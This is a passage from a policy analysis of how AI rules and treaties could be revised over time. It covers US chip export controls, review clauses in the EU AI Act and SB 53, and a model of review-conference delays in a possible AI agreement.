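Because the rule covered only chips that reached both the performance and connection-speed limits, Nvidia could comply by slowing the connections without changing the processor. In November 2022 it disclosed the A800, an A100 with connections cut to 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, based on the H100, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the performance limit. Nvidia had more than a month to prepare the A800, though, because officials had told it by letter in August 2022 that its best chips would need licences.

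Officials closed this gap in October 2023 with a revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the limit on connections. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a high enough performance density. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and the limit was 5.92, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Officials wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*.

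They also created a lower band for chips just under these limits. Export Compliance Daily reported that it covered scores from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and scores of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could notify the government of a planned shipment of these chips, and officials had 25 days to decide whether it needed a full licence.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell outside both bands because its score of 2,368 is just below 2,400 and its density of about 2.9 is just below 3.2. The H20 is weak for training, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference.

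| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States restricts chips that reach both limits | – |
| November 2022 | Nvidia discloses the A800 | 1 |
| March 2023 | Nvidia discloses the H800 | 4 |
| October 2023 | United States drops the connection limit and adds performance density | 7 |
| November 2023 | Details of the H20 emerge | 1 |
| April 2025 | United States requires a licence for the H20 | 17 |
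| July 2025 | United States says it will grant those licences | 3 |
| January 2026 | United States begins considering licences for the more powerful H200 | 6 |

Officials took eleven months to close the gap that the A800 had used, and seventeen to restrict the H20. Procedure does not explain these delays, which probably came mostly from deciding what to do about chips that everyone already knew about. The 2023 revision was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has finished commenting. It was due to take effect on 16 November, a month before the comment deadline, according to the National Law Review. On 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the new limits applied to its data-centre chips immediately. In April 2025 it needed only a letter to restrict the H20. The letter also covered other chips with the H20's memory or connection speed, which brought connection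 speed back into the controls eighteen months after officials had removed it.

Some of the later changes had little to do with technical progress. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much wider rule, covering chip exports to most of the world, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Under the January 2026 policy, officials consider licences for China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The 21,000 ceiling is more than four times the score that triggered a licence requirement in 2022. A government acting alone can loosen a limit as quickly as it can tighten one, without having to persuade other countries that the new limit is right.

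### Review clauses in European and Californian law

The EU AI Act has a separate procedure for revising its compute threshold. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. The European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The article sets no date for this, so the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary.

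A change takes four steps:

1. The Commission consults experts named by each member state.
2. It adopts a delegated act, a type of EU law that lets the Commission adjust parts of an existing one.
3. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
4. If neither objects, the change can take effect.

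To object to a change, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority, in which larger countries count for more. As with tacit acceptance in shipping, the change takes effect if neither objects. Legislators gave the Commission the power to make such changes for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

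Without changing the threshold, the Commission can also decide that a particular model below 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. An outdated threshold is therefore less harmful than it would be in a treaty that relied on the threshold alone.

For the rest of the Act, the legislators set review dates. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must report by August 2028 on how well supervision is working, among other things, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. Both reports are then due every four years. The Commission can propose amendments after any of these reviews, but Parliament and the Council would have to pass them as ordinary legislation.

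The EU made the first large amendment to its AI Act two years before the first four-yearly review. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it came into force eight months later, in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, so the change had more to do with the EU's own preparations than with new models. The eight months are still a useful benchmark for how fast 27 governments and a parliament can amend a complicated law when a deadline is close.

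California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, signed in September 2025, instead requires reviews on a fixed schedule. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties falling on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of a frontier model and its developers are still suitable and send recommendations to the legislature. The department cannot change the thresholds itself. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law, but it has no deadline for reviewing it.

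SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. These frameworks contain much of the detail about how companies test their models, so those details can change many times between the state's reviews.

### How often the science panels report

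Governments also get regular advice on AI from two international groups of scientists. The older group publishes the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In October and November 2025, the writers also published two shorter "key updates", one on capabilities and the other on safeguards and risk management, because, Bengio explained, AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly report to keep up. The first update came less than nine months after the first edition, and much of it dealt with reasoning models, which had improved quickly since then.

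The younger group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025, along with a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*). Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members are to write one summary report a year and present it to the Dialogue. They can also write briefs on particular subjects, and the panel's co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

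The panel has already used that freedom. In June 2026 it warned that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The first Dialogue met in Geneva the following month. On 22 November the panel released a brief on helping countries build their own AI capacity, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The brief recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages, since models can be less safe in languages they handle badly.

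Both groups have therefore settled on a yearly report with shorter papers in between, a more frequent schedule than parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have ever managed. Neither group can change a rule, however. The General Assembly wanted the UN panel's reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel could report that a threshold no longer identified the most capable models, but governments would have to set a new one.

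### Who could revise the rules under a draft AI treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to put these questions into treaty form. It proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and took some of its principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 2025, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published a much more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

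MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents its draft as one example of an AI agreement. In a related version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), the drafters wrote that they were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and described many of their numbers as guesses.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General would run it day to day.

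| What changes | Who acts | Agreement needed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds, the 16-chip limit or the scope of banned research, in an urgent case | Director-General | None for 30 days, then consensus of the Council | At once |
| Technical definitions and safeguards procedures | Technical body | No veto by a Council member | At any time |
| List of permitted training techniques | Technical body | No veto by a Council member | At any time |
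| Limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in one country | Executive Council | Consensus | At any time |
| Text of the agreement | Executive Council | Consensus | At any time |
| Assessment of how the agreement is working | Review conference of all parties | No voting rule | Every three years |

The Director-General's emergency power is the fastest in any of the agreements considered so far. It applies only where "inaction poses a security risk", so it is mainly a power to tighten the rules. If the Council did not approve the change within 30 days, the old threshold would return. The draft does not specify whether a Council member could veto the change before then, or whether the Director-General could issue it again afterwards.

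The wording on ordinary technical changes is also unclear. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" them, but under Article XIV it "may change" definitions and methods, subject to a veto. If the body can only propose changes, the United States and China would both have to approve a new safeguards procedure, whereas under Article XIV the procedure would take effect unless one of them vetoed it. Negotiators would need to choose, because two governments that distrust each other might often fail to approve a change that neither would bother to veto.

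Other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Once the Council agreed to an amendment, it would take effect for every party, whereas an NPT amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A party that disliked the result could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to send its larger chip clusters and other critical AI equipment abroad or make them permanently inoperable.

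The draft includes a review conference, and its clause repeats the NPT's wording about assuring that the purposes of the preamble are being realised. The drafters shortened the interval from five years to three because AI changes quickly, and wrote that it "may need to be further shortened". They described the NPT as having been adapted through its review conferences, although the IAEA's Board made the changes to safeguards. But they did not rely on a conference for their own thresholds. The Executive Council would convene the conference and invite all parties to assess how the agreement was working, but the clause does not let the parties change anything.

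Even three years would be too long to leave the numerical limits unchanged. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate the drafters cite, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one chip by the first review to have the same effect. The draft would also restrict AI research to slow this trend. The technical body would test permitted models to check whether the thresholds needed to change, but the draft sets no interval for those tests.

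They did set short intervals for routine information. Parties would update their registers of large chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A country asked to explain a suspicious activity would have five days to reply, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The drafters thought even five days might be too long.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no inspectors and no compute threshold. Its parties are to consult periodically, but the convention sets no regular interval. The organisation's Secretary General convenes their conference when necessary or when a majority of them asks. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on how it is applying the convention.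 An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, which would be a serious obstacle if the text contained numbers that needed regular updating.

### The diplomatic proposals of November 2026

World leaders and AI companies made several new proposals in November 2026, beginning with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on the 9th. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), sets no review date and creates no body that could call a review. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". They named an existing network of government AI institutes that could help make results comparable, but did not make anyone responsible for deciding when a method is out of date.

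The Canadian prime minister's office said the declaration was open to new signatories and would continue to be updated, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The updates are probably to the list of signatories, which has changed quickly. The Canadian announcement named the leaders of six countries, and two weeks later French President Emmanuel Macron put the number at 18. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration also has no review date, so its members will have no set occasion to check whether the signatories have kept their promises.

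Britain's "Manchester Compact" is still only an aim. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would seek agreement on it while chairing the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
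- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention a review. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and the standards would be a suitable place to include one. The G20 has no permanent secretariat and its chair changes every year, so unless the compact sets a date for returning to the subject, later chairs will decide whether to do so.

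At a summit in Barbados a week before Burnham's announcement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risk. allAfrica reported that it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but neither account mentions a schedule for revising it.

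The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Both already follow a yearly schedule, so governments could review the framework every year without creating a new meeting. Guterres did not propose this, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026, eleven months before the deadline.

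## Would a five-yearly review conference suit an AI agreement?

The main argument against relying on a five-yearly review conference is delay. Some verification methods for AI would need updating within months, so the conference could not keep all of them current. It might still be the right place for slower decisions.

### How long a change would wait

Suppose governments can change a verification method only at a review conference, and the need for a change arises at a random moment. If conferences are T years apart, governments wait an average of T/2 years for the next one.

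That conference may fail. If each has the same chance p of reaching agreement, governments need 1/p conferences on average to get one success. With a chance of one in two, for example, they need two. The last of these is the success, so on average 1/p − 1 conferences fail first, and each failure adds T years. The average wait is therefore:

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

NPT parties agreed on something of substance at five of their eleven conferences, which makes 1/p equal to 2.2.

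| How often conferences meet | Chance of agreement | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every five years | 5 in 11, as under the NPT | 8.5 years |
| Every five years | 3 in 5, as under the CWC | 5.8 years |
| Every five years | 9 in 10 | 3.1 years |
| Every three years | 5 in 11 | 5.1 years |
| Every year | 5 in 11 | 1.7 years |

On these assumptions, governments would gain more from meeting every year than from reaching agreement at more of the five-yearly conferences. Even if every five-yearly conference succeeded, the average wait for a revision would be two and a half years, longer than with yearly meetings that failed more than half the time.

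But the same dispute can affect successive conferences, so their outcomes are not independent. The last three NPT conferences all failed, and NTI's *Three Strikes* describes the pressures on the most recent one, including Russia's war in Ukraine, which had already prevented agreement in 2022. Waits for agreement have therefore varied widely. For a need that arose at a random moment between the 1975 and 2010 conferences, the average wait for the next agreement was 4.6 years. For one that arose just after the 2010 conference, the wait will be 21 years even if the parties agree in 2031.

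Lasting disputes would affect yearly meetings even more, because one can block several in a row. A disagreement about observers has kept BWC parties from substantive discussion at their yearly meetings since 2022. The 1.7-year figure is therefore optimistic.

Review conferences can also be delayed. The NPT conference due in 2020 took place in August 2022, after another postponement caused by the coronavirus, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a research institute.

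Finally, the formula estimates only how long a conference takes to agree on a final document, so the estimate is too low where the conference leaves someone else to develop the new method. In 2003, for example, CWC parties asked for guidelines on inspecting Schedule 1 facilities, and they adopted them nine and a half years later. The estimate is too high where another body can act without the conference, as the IAEA's Board usually has.

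### Vetoes and loopholes

When NPT parties fail to agree at a review conference, inspectors can keep measuring uranium the same way, because uranium does not change. But an AI rule can become weaker if governments don't update it, as a fixed compute threshold does when algorithms improve. A government that prefers the weaker rule can get it by refusing to agree to an update.

A conference may also be blocked by a dispute unrelated to verification. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) argues that review conferences can't ignore regional issues, such as those behind the last three NPT failures, but should not focus on them. Taiwan could easily become such an issue at an AI conference, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would probably object to its taking part as a state. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature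 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests that Taiwan could follow the rules without joining, as it already does with nuclear safeguards.

A fixed interval also helps anyone looking to exploit a loophole. A developer that knows the dates can release a product just after a conference, when the next one is five years away. If conferences reach agreement as often as the NPT's have, the average wait for the loophole to be closed is then 11 years, and never less than five. A government that can act at any time may still be slow. The United States took eleven months to close the gap that Nvidia's A800 had used, but Nvidia could not count on that delay in advance.

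Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a similar problem with limits that expire on a fixed date. If developers are confident that governments will not renew the limits, they can spend the remaining time preparing for a burst of development. The date also gives companies an obvious time to lobby. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If so, a loophole that stayed open for a year could matter more than the whole lead.

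### What a fixed cycle offers

When governments negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, they worried about committing themselves to rules on a fast-changing technology. In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco quotes an Italian delegate who feared putting future generations in "an iron corset" that might burst. Swiss diplomats could hardly imagine a permanent commitment in such a fast-developing field. A German official worried that the treaty would prevent German industry from keeping up with modern technology.

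American officials told allies that states without nuclear weapons could use the first review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to ask the nuclear powers whether the treaty was serving its purpose. They expected this to be enough, but the allies wanted more and obtained a 25-year limit on the treaty itself. Countries with few advanced chips might have similar worries about an AI agreement led by the United States and China. A conference where every party must consent would give them some control over the agreement's direction, though the NPT's history suggests they would also want other protections.

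**Stable demands.** Data centre operators who have installed meters and seals for one method would not want to replace them every few months. Their governments would want assurance that inspectors could not keep widening their access. Finke argues that a government left with too little control over its own affairs is more likely to break an agreement. This matters more for AI because governments may change their minds about its risks and benefits faster than in other fields.

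Scher and Thiergart conclude that many of the ideal tools for verifying AI agreements are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Inspectors could therefore start with frequent visits and introduce remote tools after trials. The need to test these tools is a good reason for a minimum trial period, but it could be much shorter than five years.

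The best evidence that a set date forces attention comes from two lists in the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The first contains 15 activities, mostly manufacturing, that a state must declare. The second contains nuclear equipment and materials whose export it must report every quarter. The negotiators expected technology to outgrow the lists, so they allowed the IAEA's Board to change them on the advice of a group of experts. A change takes effect after four months, without an amendment to the protocol.

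By 2023, 26 years after the Board approved the model protocol, nobody had formally proposed a change to its annexes, according to *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023). The Nuclear Suppliers Group had by then made 13 amendments to the export list on which the protocol's equipment list was based. Goodman and Stern report that the "simplified" procedure for changing the annexes has come to look like a significant hurdle.

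*The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) draws on a study of 38 technologies missing from the annexes' lists. One is the electrorefiner, which some newer methods use to reprocess spent fuel. Among the items that are listed, coolant pumps are defined by an American engineering standard that its publishers have since revised. Mayhew recommends reviewing the lists regularly, partly because using a long-neglected clause can become a political act.

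This case shows the risk of relying on a standing body alone. The Board met several times a year and had the authority to act, but it had no deadline for examining the lists. NPT parties also held five review conferences during those 26 years, but none led to a proposal. A general review every five years therefore seems to be a weak reminder. A duty to re-examine a specific list by a set date would probably work better.

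### Treaties that governments renegotiate as they learn

About half of international security treaties have a limited duration, five years on average, according to research by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos that Onderco cites. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) offers a mathematical explanation of why governments might want limited durations.

In the model, two governments do not know how an agreement will divide the gains between them, and can find out only by trying it. The simplest version has two periods, and the governments can either fix the terms for both or agree on terms for the first and then renegotiate. Both governments dislike risk, and renegotiating or breaking an agreement has a downside for them.

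Suppose an agreement lasts two periods and produces gains worth 10 in each. The two governments expect to share them equally, but one may get 8 and the other 2. Under fixed terms, they end up with 16 and 4. If they renegotiate after the first period and restore an equal split, they end up with 13 and 7, minus the cost of the talks. Neither knows beforehand which will get the smaller share, so both may accept that cost to avoid ending up with 4. Renegotiation also gives the government with the smaller share less reason to break the agreement.

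Koremenos uses the model to predict that governments are more likely to choose renegotiation when they are less certain how the gains will be divided, and less likely to choose it when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise, because they then learn less from the first period. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) later tested a related prediction, that uncertainty leads governments to limit a treaty's duration, and found strong support for it in a random sample of agreements.

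The NPT fits the model fairly well. Its parties gave it an initial 25-year term, assessed it at review conferences and made it permanent in 1995. By then some early fears had proved groundless, such as the fear that the treaty would obstruct European integration. But Onderco also credits American military assistance and security guarantees with changing the European allies' minds, so learning was not the only cause.

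An AI agreement would begin with great uncertainty about who would gain from it, which favours renegotiation. Its effects would also be hard to separate from a lot of noise. If AI progress slowed, governments might struggle to tell whether the cause was the agreement, a chip shortage, or a dead end in research.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that experience gradually settles the uncertainty, but governments might learn little about one generation of AI from experience with the last, so they might never be ready to make the terms permanent. It also assumes that bargaining power stays the same, but a government that had pulled ahead in AI could use a scheduled renegotiation to demand better terms.

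The model is also about dividing gains, not choosing inspection techniques. It supports having governments reconsider their bargain at intervals, but not making inspectors wait until then to update a list of chips.

### Splitting the work

Governments could divide these decisions between a conference and a standing body:

| Decision | Who takes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Aims of the agreement, which activities it covers, and how much access inspectors can have | Review conference, with the consent of all parties | Every five years |
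| List of chips and their speeds, compute thresholds, detection software, choice of sites | Standing body, within the conference's limits | At any time, with a yearly deadline for re-examining each |
| Urgent changes that go beyond those limits | Early conference | When the standing body or a third of the parties asks |

Revising some technical rules already has wide support. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that most researchers favour compute thresholds but acknowledge their limitations and suggest ways to revise them. Finke recommends a similar division for deciding when to relax limits on AI training. Governments would fix an initial period, and an organisation created at its start would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits afterwards.

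The conference would have to write the limits on the standing body's powers carefully. The compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the conference let the body raise a compute threshold by up to tenfold, and the threshold had to keep pace with that growth, the body would reach the maximum in less than 18 months. A rule such as "one-tenth of the largest known training run" would last longer. The IAEA's basic safeguards agreements work in a similar way. Goodman and Stern point out that these agreements define requirements by function, so inspectors can apply them to any kind of nuclear fuel cycle. The lists in the Additional Protocol are an exception, and they are the part that has gone out of date.

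The early conference is the weakest part of this arrangement. CWC members can already call a special session this way, but at an AI conference run by consensus, one party could still block the change. The standing body would therefore need the power to take temporary measures that stay in force until the conference decides.

### A chip missing from the registry

Suppose a company starts selling a new AI chip, twice as fast as Nvidia's H100, one month after a review conference. The agreement's registry covers only the chips it names, so it doesn't cover the new one.

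| Who can update the registry | How long the chip could stay outside it |
|---|---|
| Only the review conference | Almost five years at best, and about 11 on average at the NPT's rate of agreement |
| A standing body with no deadline, as under the Additional Protocol | Four months after a decision, but nobody may propose one |
| A standing body that must assess every new chip | No time, if the chip counts provisionally from its first sale |

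Under the last arrangement, the conference would already have required the registry to include every chip able to contribute to a large training run. It would also have allowed inspectors to count chips and test their speed, but not to read customers' data. The manufacturer would send the standing body a sample of any new chip before the first sale. The chip would enter the registry at the manufacturer's stated speed, and the body would correct the figure after its own tests. Inspectors could then count the new chips as they count the old ones.

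The body might find that inspectors could not tell what the new chip was doing without reading customers' data. Access to that data would exceed the conference's limits, so the body would have to call an early meeting. Until the parties agreed, inspectors would know how many of these chips each site had, but not what the chips were doing.

MIRI's draft treaty avoids much of this problem by measuring computing capacity instead of naming chips. Nine of the new chips would exceed its limit of 16 H100s from the day they were connected, and would have to be in a declared facility.

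A more unusual chip could still escape the definition. The drafters acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and that the agreement would probably need updating if a new approach to AI relied on them less. The technical body could change the definition, subject to a veto, but the Director-General's emergency power does not cover chip definitions. The Director-General could lower the cluster limit instead, but this would also affect owners of ordinary chips. Extending the emergency power to chip definitions would be simpler.

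Governments could also disagree about whether a product was an AI chip. Negotiators of the Additional Protocol had a similar disagreement about whether tritium, a material used in some nuclear weapons, was essential to making them. Their chair proposed keeping only the items that everyone accepted and pointed out that the Board could add others later, but the Board has never done so. An AI registry could avoid this by keeping a disputed chip on the list until the body agreed to remove it.

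### Would major powers give a standing body this authority?

The United States and China might refuse to let anyone else change the rules for such a valuable industry. MIRI's drafters expect both to insist on a veto and on checking compliance for themselves. Finke warns that governments might disagree with a council of experts about which risks matter most or how cautious to be, and would see its decisions as a limit on their sovereignty. Finke suggests, among other things, asking the experts narrower questions. For example, they could judge how fast a chip is, which governments could check for themselves, rather than whether AI is safe enough to continue.

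The Additional Protocol shows that governments can agree to delegate this kind of decision. In 1996 some negotiators wanted each state, or the IAEA's yearly General Conference, to approve changes to the two lists. The negotiators eventually left the decision to the Board, advised by a group of experts that any IAEA member could join. A state with a protocol has therefore accepted that the Board can add to what the state must report, even if the state has no seat on the Board. But the Board has never used this power, so nobody knows how a powerful government would react. The lists also only require reports and do not stop anyone from making or selling the listed items.

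The United States and China may not join an agreement unless each has a veto. A council of these two would have fewer members able to block a change than a conference of all parties, but it would not necessarily keep objections to a minimum. Such a council would have excluded Russia, which blocked the NPT text in 2022, but not the United States, which blocked the one in 2015. Drafters could limit the effect of vetoes by letting routine additions to the chip list stand unless both members objected. Each member would then have to accept some additions it disliked, and the two might agree to this only for changes that did not restrict what they could build.

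The right to withdraw would give governments further protection. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far. MIRI's drafters prefer twelve months. With a shorter notice period, a government would risk less by delegating, but it could also more easily threaten to leave whenever it disliked a decision.

What governments would accept depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is. Finke argues that the fear of nuclear war led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or intrusive, and assumes that those willing to negotiate limits on AI would feel similarly. If the major powers still refused to delegate anything, the next best choice would be a yearly meeting of all parties devoted to technical rules. Each party would keep its veto, but a blocked change could be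 raised again after one year instead of five.

### Where the two sides differ

Supporters of a fixed review cycle and supporters of a strong standing body can both want the body to update the chip list and all parties to agree on the treaty's aims. Their remaining disagreements are about how governments and institutions behave.

| Question | Evidence for giving the conference more control | Evidence for giving the standing body more control |
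|---|---|---|
| Will a standing body update its methods without a deadline? | By 2023 the IAEA's Board had never changed the Additional Protocol's lists | The IAEA revised its State-level approach between 2019 and 2024 |
| Can a standing body keep working when governments quarrel? | New START's commission stopped meeting when Russia refused to attend | The IAEA's Board voted to report Iran four months after the 2026 NPT conference failed |
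| Does regular consent make governments more willing to comply? | European allies wanted a chance to reconsider the NPT before they joined | States went on accepting Additional Protocols after the conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed |
| Can governments separate methods from obligations? | Negotiators of the Additional Protocol could not agree on whether to list tritium | New START's commission changed inspection rules without a new ratification |

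The evidence on deadlines is mixed, but setting one takes little effort. When members quarrel, how a body makes decisions seems to matter more than how often it meets. The IAEA's Board could outvote Russia and China over Iran, while Russia could stop New START's commission by not attending. A standing AI body that needed the agreement of both the United States and China would be more like New START's commission.

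The evidence on consent is the weakest. The European allies' demands show what they wanted before joining the NPT, but not whether later conferences made them more willing to admit inspectors.

The line between methods and obligations may be the hardest to settle in an AI agreement, because the same number can be part of both. A standing body that lowered a compute threshold to keep up with better algorithms would be updating a method. But if developers had to stop training above that threshold, the same decision would also ban work that was previously legal.
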